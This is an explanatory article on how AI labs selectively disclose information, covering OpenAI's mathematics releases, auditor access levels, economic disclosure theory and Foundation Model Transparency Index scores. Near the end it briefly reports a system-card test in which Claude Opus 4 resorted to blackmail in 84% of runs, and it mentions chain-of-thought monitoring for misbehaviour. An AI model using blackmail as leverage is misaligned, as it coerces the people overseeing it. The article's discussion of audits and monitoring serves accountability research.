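# Selective Disclosure by AI Labs and How Outsiders Can Audit What Is Withheld

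## What AI developers publish and what they keep back

Selective disclosure is the practice of publishing some information about an AI system while withholding other information that bears on the same claims. The companies that build the largest models publish research papers, test scores, safety reports and sometimes the models themselves. They withhold most of what an outsider would need to check those publications, above all the training data, the amount of computing power and the details of the tests. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) uses the term to describe how developers evaluate proprietary and unreleased systems mostly in-house and make only some of the methods and outcomes public.

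### The Poincaré papers

In early December 2026, OpenAI posted six papers disproving the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a long-standing problem in topology. The conjecture held that any smooth four-dimensional space with the topology of a sphere can be mapped onto the ordinary sphere by a smooth map with a smooth inverse. The papers construct "exotic" spheres, which have the same topology but no such map. OpenAI has neither named nor released the internal model that wrote the papers.

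Anyone with a computer can check the main result, a claimed disproof of the smooth 4D Poincaré conjecture, without OpenAI's permission or help. OpenAI published the proof in Lean, a programming language in which software verifies every step. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *王炸！OpenAI官宣攻克四维庞加莱猜想，难度比肩黎曼猜想* (2026), reported that OpenAI had not yet run the checker when it posted the files. A third-party site ran it the next day, and the core theorem compiled in 74 minutes, with no unfinished steps and no axioms beyond Lean's standard ones. Another site, Go Check Yourself, describes its own inspection in *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026). It saved a fixed copy of the release, scanned 327,902 lines of Lean for gaps and found none, and compared the formal statement with the textbook conjecture.

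The Lean proof covers only some of the results, though. GeekRadar explained in *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) that one exotic sphere is enough to disprove the conjecture, and that OpenAI's release note excludes the companion results, such as the existence of infinitely many exotic spheres, from the formal proof. The lead paper also takes a different route from the Lean proof, building on methods that the mathematician Kim Morrison helped to develop. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026), Morrison pointed out that this route has no Lean proof yet.

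Readers get far less information about how the result came about. 新智元 reported that OpenAI has not disclosed the computing cost of the Poincaré work. Neither that account nor GeekRadar's gives the number of attempts, describes any human guidance, or mentions the training data.

OpenAI had been more forthcoming in October, when it released 722 papers from an internal model at once. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI reported that the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, and it published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results along with statistics on the problems attempted. The model solved 377 of roughly 4,000 problems, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, and a person edited only one of the papers. OpenAI said that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, as Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds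 more results on major math problems*. The October announcement, too, contained nothing about training data.

A proof is valid regardless of what it cost or how many attempts failed before it, but those facts matter for judging what the model can do. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented "a selection of ten results", each found for less than $2,000 at the prices of an existing model. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had not said how many other problems had used up $2,000 without being solved. If the August model failed as often as the October one, and a failure cost as much as a success, the average cost per solved problem, counting failures, would have been about $21,000. A February exercise left no such doubt, because outside mathematicians had set the problems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reported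 running a model on all ten.

Where a result came from can be as contentious as what it cost. In September OpenAI announced that an internal model had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. This time the company did give a price, which *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Axios, 2026) reported as "millions of dollars", along with roughly 10,000 agents. But rumours about where the proof had come from were already circulating among mathematicians, as Howlett reported in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, and OpenAI denied all the allegations. A proof checker cannot resolve such a dispute. Axios said it raised the question of whether researchers can trust the companies' tools with discoveries they have not yet published. To answer that, outsiders would need records of what went into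 the model and what its users typed.

*Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) has since set out what mathematicians want companies to disclose. It comes from AGMAI, an independent advisory group that surveyed the field and received over 600 replies. It recommends that a company publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. For a large batch, it recommends that the company also explain how it chose the problems and report how many of similar difficulty the model failed to solve. By these standards, the October release did fairly well and the Poincaré release did rather badly.

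### Neither secrecy nor falsehood

Selective disclosure falls between secrecy and false reporting. A company that trains a model and uses it in-house without telling anyone is keeping a secret, so outsiders learn nothing but have no claim to misjudge. A company that reports a score its model never achieved has made a false statement, which one honest rerun of the test can expose. With selective disclosure, every published sentence may be true, but readers can still be misled. For example, a company might report ten successes without saying whether it made ten attempts or a hundred.

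Selective disclosure, as defined here, requires a choice to withhold something, whatever the motive. Quanta Magazine reported that only about half of the October results had Lean proofs at the time of release, because OpenAI had hurried to publish on the advisory group's recommendation. The Lean proofs for the other half were unfinished, so OpenAI was not withholding them. OpenAI presumably has records of the prompts and cost of the Poincaré papers, so leaving those out would count as selective disclosure.

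### How a model is made, and what can be told at each stage

A language model is a long list of numbers called weights. A committee of the California Assembly describes training as an optimization problem, in which the developer's software repeatedly adjusts the weights to bring the model's predictions closer to what actually comes next. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the developer trains the model on an enormous body of text and often images. The developer could publish the sources and quantity of the data, the model's size and the computing power used, or it might give only a cut-off date and a phrase about publicly available data.

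Developers then make this text predictor useful by training it further on worked examples, people's ratings of its answers, and tasks such as mathematics and programming that software can score. Companies often describe the behaviour they are aiming for, but they usually don't publish the examples, the instructions to raters or the scoring programs. These can matter a great deal when interpreting test results, because a model that has practised on tasks much like those in a benchmark will do better on that benchmark.

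Staff, and sometimes outsiders, then evaluate the model by running it on standard sets of questions, trying to make it misbehave, and testing whether it could help with something like a cyberattack. The scores are easy to publish, but the choices behind them are less visible, including how many tries the model had at each question, what tools it could use, which version was tested, and which tests the company ran but did not report.

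Developers can begin using a model internally soon after its training starts. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, training of the model that solved Navier–Stokes started on August 28, 2026. Axios dates the start of work on the problem to September 1, four days later. By early October the model had produced hundreds of further results, and the public still could not use it. An internal model can therefore do consequential work for months before the publications that normally accompany a release, and the company decides whether outsiders hear of it in the meantime.

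Developers often release models gradually. OpenAI gave GPT‑6 Astra to a limited set of organizations first and to paying users over the following days. Once they have access, outsiders can run their own tests, but only on the version the company chooses to serve.

### The usual artifacts

Each published item, or artifact, exposes a different part of this process. A research paper describes a method or a finding, sometimes in enough detail for others to repeat it. A benchmark table lists scores on standard tests. For example, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test built from puzzle-like games. Another laboratory can quickly compare its own model's scores with these figures, but it needs the questions and the exact test conditions to reproduce them.

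A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. In a risk report, the developer goes further and argues for how dangerous it believes its systems to be. Risk reports often have a public version and a fuller private one, and outside reviewers have sometimes disputed the redactions, the passages that the company removed before publication. These documents have no fixed list of contents that every company follows. Partly for this reason, researchers have begun to score developers on what they disclose, and they have found that the scores are falling.

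Some developers also publish the weights, which lets anyone with suitable hardware run the model, examine its internals and train it further. People often call such models open source, but this is misleading because the weights are only the outcome of training. Nobody can recover the full training text from them. A model may reproduce fragments it has memorized, but these do not amount to a list of sources. The weights also do not contain the code that filtered the data, the failed training runs or the results of internal tests. A company can release the whole model and still withhold the evidence on whether it trained on pirated books or on the answers to a benchmark.

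### Reasons for keeping things back

The most familiar reason for withholding information is commercial. A rival who learned a company's data mixture or training recipe could copy work that was very expensive to develop. This is a sound reason to keep the recipe from the public. It is a weaker reason to keep it from a regulator or an auditor bound by confidentiality, and it hardly justifies withholding the number of mathematics problems a model failed to solve.

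The risk of misuse is companies' strongest reason for withholding weights, because anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards through further training. It is also a reason to withhold the details of dangerous tests. If a laboratory finds a prompt that gets its model to explain how to make a virus more contagious, it should not publish the prompt, but it can still report that it ran the test, who carried it out and how often the safeguards failed. Quanta Magazine reported that OpenAI intends to release its mathematics model once it deems the model safe. That concern is a reason to delay access to the model, but not to conceal how the model made its discoveries.

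Copyright is a more awkward reason for secrecy because the secrecy protects the company itself. A full list of the books and articles in a training set would show who might sue. The company has an ordinary interest in not volunteering evidence against itself, but rights holders have an equally ordinary interest in learning whether anyone copied their work, and nothing about this conflict suggests that the company should be the one to settle it.

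Training data also contains names, addresses, medical details and private conversations. Publishing the raw text would expose people who never agreed to it, but a company could disclose the text's sources, its size and when it was collected while exposing hardly anyone.

Keeping test questions private makes scores better evidence of what a model can do. Questions that circulate on the internet can end up in the next model's training data, and that model may then recall the answers without working them out. Researchers call this contamination. Only the questions need to stay private, and only while the test is in use. Developers and testing groups can still publish how many questions there were, how they marked the answers and how many tries the model had.

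Companies have also argued that outsiders do not need deeper access. Casper and colleagues cite Google's 2021 comments on the European Union's draft AI Act, where the company argued that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code. They call the claim unsubstantiated. They propose controlling the risk of leaks through software that lets auditors work on a model without copying it, secure rooms, and legal agreements like those auditors already sign in other industries. If such arrangements work, labs could show the material to a few people despite most of the reasons above for not publishing it.

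### Who is looking, and how far in

Auditors, in the broad sense of people outside the developer who check its claims, differ in what they can obtain. A public researcher has only what the company has released to everyone. A contracted evaluator tests a model under an agreement with the developer, often before release, and the agreement may limit what the evaluator can publish. An embedded evaluator works inside the company with access close to an employee's. A regulator can compel a company to produce documents where a statute gives it that power, and a court can order a company to hand over evidence in a lawsuit, though usually only evidence relevant to the case.

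Casper and colleagues borrowed some of their terms for auditors' access from software testing and added two of their own, "de facto white-box" and "outside-the-box".

| Level of access | What the auditor gets | What becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to send inputs and read outputs | Standard tests; attempts to provoke bad behaviour by trial and error |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities behind each word of the output | Attacks that use those probabilities as a guide |
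| De facto white-box | The ability to run any procedure on the model, but not to copy its weights | Study of the model's internal workings; more efficient attacks; fine-tuning, which is further training that can bring out hidden abilities |
| White-box | The full model, weights included | The same, plus copying |
| Outside-the-box | Information around the model: training data, code, documentation, deployment details, internal test results | Checks on the data and methods; better-aimed tests |

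Outside-the-box access, in the last row, can come with or without the kinds of access in the other rows. A researcher who downloads open weights has white-box access but may know nothing about the training data, while a court's expert may read through the training data without ever sending the model a question. Outside-the-box access also varies widely in depth, from a short summary document to complete records of training and testing.

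Time also limits what an audit can find. An evaluator who gets the full model three days before release may learn less than one who has more limited access for two months. For these reasons, Casper and colleagues argue that nobody can interpret an audit without knowing what access the auditors had and what methods they used. A finding of no dangerous capabilities is weak evidence if the auditors could only type questions into a finished product, and much stronger evidence if they could retrain the model to draw such capabilities out. A developer that publishes the finding but omits the terms of access is disclosing selectively about the audit itself.

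## What economic theory says about silence

A reader who notices a gap in a company's safety report has to decide whether the gap is innocent or the company is hiding bad news. Economists took up this problem around 1980, with salesmen and their customers in mind. They first concluded that, under certain conditions, the reader should assume the worst, and a company that knows this will publish everything.

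### The unravelling argument

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) explained the idea with boxes of apples. The seller may withhold the number of apples in a box but may not lie about it. If he labels a box "at least six", buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, because with seven he would have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, buyers should conclude that a box with no label is empty.

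The process is easier to see with many people deciding at once. Smith's Stanford lecture slides, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, use the example of students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. Suppose only those with 3.8 or more reveal their grades, perhaps to employers. Employers will then assume that a silent student has the silent group's average, 2.9, so every student between 2.9 and 3.8 would do better by revealing. Once they do, the silent group's average falls to 2.45, and those above 2.45 reveal as well. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the very worst students have nothing to gain by revealing.

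Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved the result for a salesman who holds several facts about a product and can report each one exactly, vaguely or not at all. Let E[q | x] be the buyer's estimate of quality q given all the facts x, and E[q | r(x)] the estimate given the salesman's report. The salesman gains from a higher estimate and can always tell the whole truth, so he never chooses a report that makes E[q | r(x)] lower than E[q | x]. But a buyer who understands how the salesman behaves can't overestimate quality on average, so the two estimates must be equal in every case, and nothing that matters to the buyer stays hidden. Milgrom called the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

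The argument assumes that buyers can verify what the seller discloses, that disclosure is free, that buyers know the seller has the information, and that they draw the right conclusion when he withholds it. Grossman and Milgrom were not writing about AI developers, so applying their work to the industry is an inference. How suspicious a reader should be depends on which of these assumptions hold for the information the developer withheld.

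### When the company may not know

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers an explanation for why managers seemed reluctant to release information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without affecting the firm's future earnings. In the model, a manager sometimes has no information and cannot prove this, so managers with bad news can keep quiet and pass for managers with no news.

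A small example shows how much cover this gives them. Suppose a company's quality can be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and the company knows its own quality with probability p. If it knows, it publishes any value above some threshold t. The silent companies are then a mixture. A share 1 − p of all companies know nothing, and their average quality is 1/2. A further share pt know that they fall below t, and their average is t/2. Readers' estimate of a silent company is the average over both groups:

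[(1 − p)/2 + pt²/2] / [(1 − p) + pt]

A company exactly at the threshold gains nothing either way, so this estimate must equal t. Rearranging gives

(p/2)t² + (1 − p)t − (1 − p)/2 = 0

| Chance p that a company knows its quality | Threshold t | Share of all companies that stay silent | Share of silent companies that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | none |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |
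| 0.8 | 0.31 | 45% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |

Unravelling is complete when every company knows its quality, but not when even a few have nothing to report. If one company in a hundred has nothing to report, nine others can withhold what they know and be mistaken for it. In every row, readers should still expect a silent company to be worse than average, because t is always below the overall average of 0.5. But at p = 0.5 most silent companies have nothing to report, so a reader who accuses any one of them of hiding something will usually be wrong.

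For an AI developer, p depends on the item. A company knows roughly how much computing it used and where it got its training data, so ignorance can hardly explain OpenAI's silence about the cost of its Poincaré papers. Smith similarly argues that when managers of ordinary firms clearly have the information, the cost of disclosing it is the more likely reason for their silence. Dye's model better fits cases like drug trials, where outsiders don't know when the company gets the results.

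As with drug trials, a missing result from a dangerous-capability test is ambiguous. If a system card doesn't report whether the model could help someone make a pathogen, the developer may have found something alarming or may never have run the test. A list of the tests it ran, even without the results, would remove much of the doubt. Past reports would too, because a developer that reported a test on its last model evidently knows how to run it on the next one.

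### When disclosure is costly

In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia dropped a different premise. In his model every manager has information, but releasing it costs a fixed amount c, perhaps because competitors will use it. A company publishes only if its quality minus c is at least as high as readers' estimate of a silent company's quality. In the example with quality between 0 and 1, companies below some threshold t stay silent, and their average quality is t/2. A company exactly at the threshold does equally well by publishing or staying silent, so t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c.

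If the cost c is 0.1, every company with a value above 0.2 publishes, and readers correctly value the silent ones at 0.1 on average. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) summarizes Verrecchia's result that a higher cost raises the threshold. Once c reaches 0.5, nobody publishes. Silence then carries no information, so the best estimate of a silent company's value is the overall average.

That may be roughly true of training recipes. Leading developers generally keep theirs secret, so readers can infer little about a recipe's quality from one company's refusal to publish it. But c is close to zero for the number of mathematics problems a model failed to solve, so readers have more reason to suspect that a withheld figure is unflattering.

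In the models that Smith reviews, a firm tends to disclose good news that would lead rivals to produce less, such as progress on its own technology, and to withhold good news that would encourage them to produce more. A high benchmark score is arguably the first kind of news and a training method the second, which would help explain why AI companies advertise their scores but keep their methods secret.

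Zhu's *Verrecchia (1983)* suggests that firms might delay their reports because the competitive cost of releasing information falls with time, and the threshold for disclosure falls with it. By this logic, a trade secret is a decent excuse for silence about a new model but a poor one once everyone has overtaken that model.

A common criticism of Verrecchia's model is that it assumes disclosure costs every firm the same, whatever its news. Publishing a list of training sources, for example, would be cheap for a developer that had licensed everything, but might expose one that had used pirated books to huge damages. The second developer could truthfully say that disclosure would be expensive, and readers would still be right to suspect it.

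### When outsiders cannot check

Grossman confined his main argument to claims that a third party could easily verify, such as a diamond's weight, and excluded a promise that a product will "make the buyer happy". If nobody can check a claim, the worst seller can make it as easily as the best one, so buyers learn little from whether a seller makes it.

OpenAI's Lean proof of its Poincaré result is close to ideal in how easily outsiders can verify it, but most of what AI companies withhold is much harder to check. If a developer published the amount of computing it used, outsiders would largely have to trust the figure, and they might not be able to tell an incomplete list of training sources from a complete one. An honest company therefore gets less credit for disclosing than it deserves, and has less reason to disclose.

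Completeness is the hardest thing to verify, and Milgrom acknowledged that his basic model assumes the buyer can in effect check even the statement "I have reported everything I know". He also considered a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those he has seen. That is sensible, but it requires knowing how many facts the salesman had to choose from. Readers of a benchmark table seldom know how many results the lab had to choose from.

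Grossman offered a partial remedy for claims that nobody can verify. A car buyer can't easily judge how well a car was built, but can tell when it breaks down. A full warranty against breakdowns can therefore stand in for a description of the car's quality, and buyers should distrust a seller who offers anything less. The equivalent for an AI developer would be to accept liability for the harm its models do. The comparison is imperfect because Grossman assumed that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the quality of the product. The harm a model does also depends on what its users try to do with it, so even a careful developer might refuse to cover all of that harm.

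### How people actually read silence

Economists can most directly test the remaining premise, that the audience draws the right conclusion. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) tested it in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* with 324 participants, most of them undergraduates, at a Harvard Business School laboratory. In each of 45 rounds, a computer drew a number from 1 to 5 and showed it to a "sender", who could either report it truthfully or say nothing. A "receiver" then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more when the guess was high. The game satisfied the other premises by design, since reports were true and free and everyone knew that the sender had seen the number.

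If unravelling were complete, senders would report every number except perhaps 1, and receivers would guess 1 whenever a sender stayed silent. Senders reported about 95% of the 4s and 5s and just over 80% of the 3s, but only 44.5% of the 2s. Among participants who kept the same role throughout and got no feedback, receivers guessed 2.24 on average when the sender stayed silent, but the hidden numbers averaged 1.73. A sender with a 2 therefore did better by hiding it.

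The receivers erred because they misjudged how senders behaved. They knew that senders almost never reported a 1, but they underestimated how often senders reported a 2 or a 3, so they overestimated the chance that a hidden number was a 2 or a 3. Playing both roles did not correct this, and neither did higher stakes. When Jin and colleagues multiplied the stakes by ten, receivers still fell about 9% short of the best expected payoff, compared with 10.5% before, and the difference was not statistically significant.

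Prompt feedback did make guesses more accurate. Some participants learned the true number after every round, and in the last 15 rounds their guesses after silence averaged 1.50, against a true average of 1.46. Even then unravelling was incomplete, since senders withheld a third of the 2s in the last five rounds. After round 45, participants saw statistics once on how often senders had reported each number, but these made no significant difference.

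Other experiments support the theory better. Jin and colleagues cite a 1989 study by Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey in which buyers bid against each other for assets of unknown quality, and both prices and the quality of the undisclosed assets unraveled as the theory predicts. Professional investors may likewise interpret an AI company's omissions more shrewdly than students guessing numbers in an experiment. For most customers and voters, the version without feedback seems the better comparison, because they rarely find out what a company withheld, let alone soon enough to learn from it.

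*The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (Mathios, 2000) provides field evidence from salad dressing. It uses label information and supermarket scanner data from before and after a United States law made nutrition labels compulsory on most foods. While labelling was voluntary, every low-fat dressing had a label and most of the fattier ones did not. Economists would expect roughly this pattern, but the unlabelled dressings still varied widely in fat content. After labels became compulsory, sales of the fattiest dressings fell significantly.

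Shoppers therefore had not been assuming the worst about every unlabelled bottle, or the labels would have told them nothing new. They may still have been perfectly rational. In Verrecchia's model, rational shoppers value every silent product at the average of the silent group, so the worst product in that group loses value when the truth comes out. Supermarket data can't easily distinguish naivety from this rational averaging, but laboratory experiments can do so more easily. Under either explanation, voluntary labelling had left out information that shoppers used once they had it.

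Mandatory disclosure can also change the product. Food makers had to start listing trans fat in 2006, and researchers at the USDA Economic Research Service found that the trans fat content of food declined between 2005 and 2010. Labeling may not explain the whole decline, since companies had other reasons to worry about trans fat in those years. An AI developer that expects to publish an embarrassing test result has a similar reason to fix the model first.

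### The incentive not to look

A company can also avoid publishing bad news by never discovering it. Jin and colleagues cite a 1985 model by Matthews and Postlewaite, in which sellers may decline to gather data on their products' quality so that nobody can later demand it. A legal duty to publish known risks could give companies more reason not to look for them.

The example with quality between 0 and 1 shows why. Suppose a company can run a test that reveals its quality, and nobody expects it to. If it says nothing, readers value it at 0.5. With no duty to publish, it could test in secret, publish any result above 0.5 and withhold the others. Its average valuation would then be 0.625, so the test is worth running if it costs less than 0.125. Now suppose the law requires the company to publish every result it has, and it obeys. Its average valuation with testing is 0.5, the same as without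 testing, but it still has to pay for the test. Worse, readers no longer have reason to suspect a silent company of hiding bad results, because if everyone obeys the law, it must have no results to report.

AI developers have other reasons to test their models. They want to find faults before their customers do, and a serious accident would be ruinous. These reasons are strongest for faults that annoy paying users and weaker for harms that would fall mostly on people who aren't customers, such as an attack with a biological weapon built with a model's help. A developer might also hesitate to publish a good result. Jin and colleagues mention a 2011 model by Grubb in which firms hold back favourable news because publishing it would make later silence harder to explain.

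Lawmakers could extend the duty to the testing itself. If the law requires a developer to run a particular test and publish the result, the developer can no longer claim not to know the result, and p in Dye's model goes to 1. But lawmakers can only require tests that somebody has already thought of, and a developer can run a required test badly. It might give the model one attempt at each task where a determined attacker would make a thousand, and then truthfully report that it found no danger. Lawmakers who require a test therefore need to specify how hard the testers must try, or give the job to someone outside the company.

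## Scored surveys of how much developers disclose

A gap in a developer's disclosures is more suspicious when comparable developers publish the missing information. Since 2023, researchers from Stanford, MIT, Princeton and elsewhere have used the Foundation Model Transparency Index to track which developers publish what. A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many uses, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

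### How the Index works

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of the index, scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators. A company gets one point for each item it discloses about its flagship model. Of the indicators, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model itself and its tests, and 36 concern how people use it and under what rules. No newer edition had appeared by early December 2026, so the latest scores are for models that their makers have since replaced, such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3.

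Each indicator has a threshold. To earn the point for "Is the size of the data used in building the model disclosed?", a developer must give the size of each type of data to at least one significant figure. The *IBM Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, the center that houses the Index, records that IBM earned the point by reporting 12 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic replied that the information was proprietary and did not earn it. No company earned the point for contamination, which requires a developer to state, for every capability test it reports, how much of the test overlaps with the training data and how it measured the overlap.

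Companies supply much of the evidence themselves. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information on their own, but in 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and 14 did. In 2025 only 7 of the 23 companies they contacted agreed to submit one. One of the others said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. The researchers wrote reports for six more companies, using an AI agent to help with the search.

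Two researchers then score every indicator independently. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 judgments and settled the rest by discussion. Each company gets a week to respond to its draft scores, and the exchange often continues by email or in meetings. These responses raised the average score by 9.7 points, but the team has the final word. For example, the indicator "Are all basic model properties disclosed?" requires a company to disclose its model's input and output types, size, components and architecture. Anthropic argued that it published most of these and should either get the point or have the indicator split up. The team refused, so Anthropic got zero on this indicator, the same score as a company that had published none of these properties.

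### The 2025 scores

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports an average score of 37 for 2023. The average rose to 58 in 2024 and fell to just under 41 in 2025.

| Company | 2025 score | Change since 2024 | Flagship model's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | +31 | Open |
| Writer | 72 | +16 | Closed |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | −9 | Open |
| Anthropic | 46 | −5 | Closed |
| Google | 41 | −6 | Closed |
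| Amazon | 39 | −2 | Closed |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 | Closed |
| DeepSeek | 32 | New | Open |
| Meta | 31 | −29 | Open |
| Alibaba | 26 | New | Open |
| Mistral | 18 | −37 | Closed |
| Midjourney | 14 | New | Closed |
| xAI | 14 | New | Closed |

The companies fall into three groups, with averages of 78, 36 and 15. Most of the best-known developers are in the middle one.

Companies disclose least about the properties of their training data, such as its size and languages, earning 15% of the available points on average. They averaged 25% on how much people use the models and for what, and 26% on computing power. Ten of the 13 companies disclosed nothing about the environmental impact of building their models. Companies averaged 69% on their acceptable-use policies, which customers need to read and which reveal little to rivals.

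Wan and colleagues attribute the silence about data and computing partly to copyright lawsuits and competition. They also conclude that companies have a good deal of choice, because IBM earned all 34 points for what goes into a model while Mistral and Midjourney earned none. That is true, but IBM may have less to lose by disclosing. It estimated that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million to build, and a leading laboratory would probably learn little from how it was made. Developers disclose least about computing power for the models that, by outside estimates, used the most of it, as Verrecchia's model of costly disclosure would predict.

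A developer's customers also affect how much it discloses. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses. These customers take on some of the risk when they build a model into their own products, so they may ask harder questions than people using a chatbot at home.

### How much of the fall is real

Roughly two-thirds of the 17-point fall in the average comes from scoring different companies, so it is a poor measure of how much companies' behaviour changed. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell by about 6 points, from 55 to 49. The five companies that dropped out had averaged more than 60, and the four newcomers averaged less than 22.

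Even the smaller fall is hard to interpret because the researchers rewrote most of the test in 2025. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only 9 were unchanged. Several of the others became stricter. For example, the old version gave a point for any clear description of several of a model's capabilities, while the new one requires a list of those the developer specifically targeted in the later stages of training. Some changes made points easier to earn, such as asking for the five largest data sources rather than all of them.

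A company's participation also affects how much information a survey captures. In 2024, companies that submitted reports published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports that year but not in 2025, so the team relied on what it could find, at least until the companies saw their draft scores. On average, for the six companies it covered this way, the human researchers overlooked information on 13 indicators per company that the AI agent found, and the agent missed information on 8.

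The best evidence of a real decline comes from comparing companies' answers to the same question across years. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. Meta gave the number of chips it used in 2024, but only their type and total running time in 2025. AI21 Labs reported a training set of 1.2 trillion tokens, then stopped giving a figure. The data-size indicator in Stanford CRFM's *IBM* (2024) is worded almost the same as in 2025, so a stricter standard can't explain AI21's lost point. These are examples that Wan and colleagues chose, not a full count.

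The headline of Stanford HAI's announcement of the results, *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), is therefore accurate for Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, but not for IBM or Writer. Excluding IBM and Writer, the companies scored in both years fell by about 15 points on average. Some of that drop is surely due to the new indicators, but measuring exactly how much would require scoring the 2024 reports against the 2025 indicators.

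### Open weights, closed recipes

Developers that release their flagship model's weights scored an average of 50 in 2025, compared with 35 for those that don't. This gap depends heavily on the scores of IBM and AI21 Labs. The median open developer scored 32, below the median of 37 for closed developers. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba let anyone download their models but explain fairly little about how they made them.

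*What Carries Forward?* (2026) applied 24 of the Index's requirements, all on pretraining, to 41 releases of open models. Those it classed as merely open-weight met 5.2 of the requirements on average, and none met more than 10. Those it classed as open source or reproducible averaged 16.1, and none met fewer than 14. The gap shows how little of the required information comes with the weights alone. Its size is not very surprising, because a developer that wants others to be able to reproduce a model has to publish much of that information.

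Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, requires.

### Counting what system cards contain

A system card, or any other document published with a model, can be full of results and still leave out what a reader needs to check them. Wan and colleagues found the following among their 13 companies, drawing on system cards, websites and the companies' own reports:

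| What the company disclosed | Number of companies |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Code and prompts for repeating those tests | 2 |
| Results of risk tests, published at release | 4 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
| Names of the outside parties it hired to evaluate risks | 5 |
| Tests of how well its safeguards work | 3 |

Twelve companies published evidence of their models' capabilities, but only four published risk results at release. Companies have more reason to publish capability scores, which help sell a model, than risk results, which might help someone sue them.

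Other surveys have used different questions and produced very different scores. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scored 39 models on 21 questions about documentation under the EU AI Act. The average was 64%, compared with 41 on the Index. Apertus 70B, which its Swiss developers designed with the Act in mind, came first with 90%. Two small Llama 3.2 models from Meta and two open-weight models from OpenAI each scored 74%, whereas on the Index Meta scored 31 and OpenAI 35 for their flagship models. The two surveys don't contradict each other, because they covered different models as well as different questions, but a score means little to a reader who doesn't know which questions were used.

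*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) covers a narrower subject, the monitoring of a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers) for signs of misbehaviour. It checked the latest system cards and research from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI against five indicators about such monitoring. It singled out the system card for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking as the first from any developer to report, as part of a standard release, how much it helps to monitor the reasoning. The paper chose its indicators by rating candidates from 1 to 5, but it defined only the two ends of that scale, so the selection is partly a matter of judgment.

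The length of a document is a poor guide to how much it discloses. Companies' answers to the Index team have grown longer over the years, partly because the team asked for self-contained answers and partly because companies now write out their refusals. Anthropic used the same sentence about competitive advantages and intellectual property for 27 of the 100 indicators. Google acknowledged withholding information on 30 and sometimes explained why at length, for instance that figures on computing could help competitors work out its methods.

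A long document can also cover some topics in detail and say little about others. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 reports dozens of risk test results, some of them unflattering, including a scenario in which Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 84% of runs. But Anthropic earned no points for disclosing the properties of its training data or its computing power. A novelist wondering whether her books were in the training data would learn almost nothing from the system card.

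### What a score leaves out

The researchers who score these surveys check whether a company has given an answer, but can seldom check whether it is true. IBM's figures for Granite 3.0 8B, for example, are only partly consistent. IBM reported 832,102 chip-hours for the final training run, which at its assumed price of $2.25 an hour comes to about $1.9 million, close to the $2 million it gave as the run's cost. But it also said that it trained the model on 768 chips over 120 days. Running continuously, those chips would have used about 2.2 million chip-hours, more than two and a half times the reported figure. IBM got the points for duration and hardware without explaining the difference, which may have an innocent cause, such as long pauses or the use of fewer chips for part of the run.

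Stanford's center also has partnerships with IBM and Google. Wan and colleagues disclosed these and said they had not affected the results. The team publishes each company's answers and the reasons for every score, so readers can check for favouritism themselves. Some of the judgments are debatable. IBM's figures for computing power, energy and emissions are for Granite 3.0, although the Index lists Granite 3.3 as its flagship. Anthropic named Google and Amazon as its cloud partners but got no point for disclosing its computing provider, because it had not said who provided the computing for Claude Opus 4.

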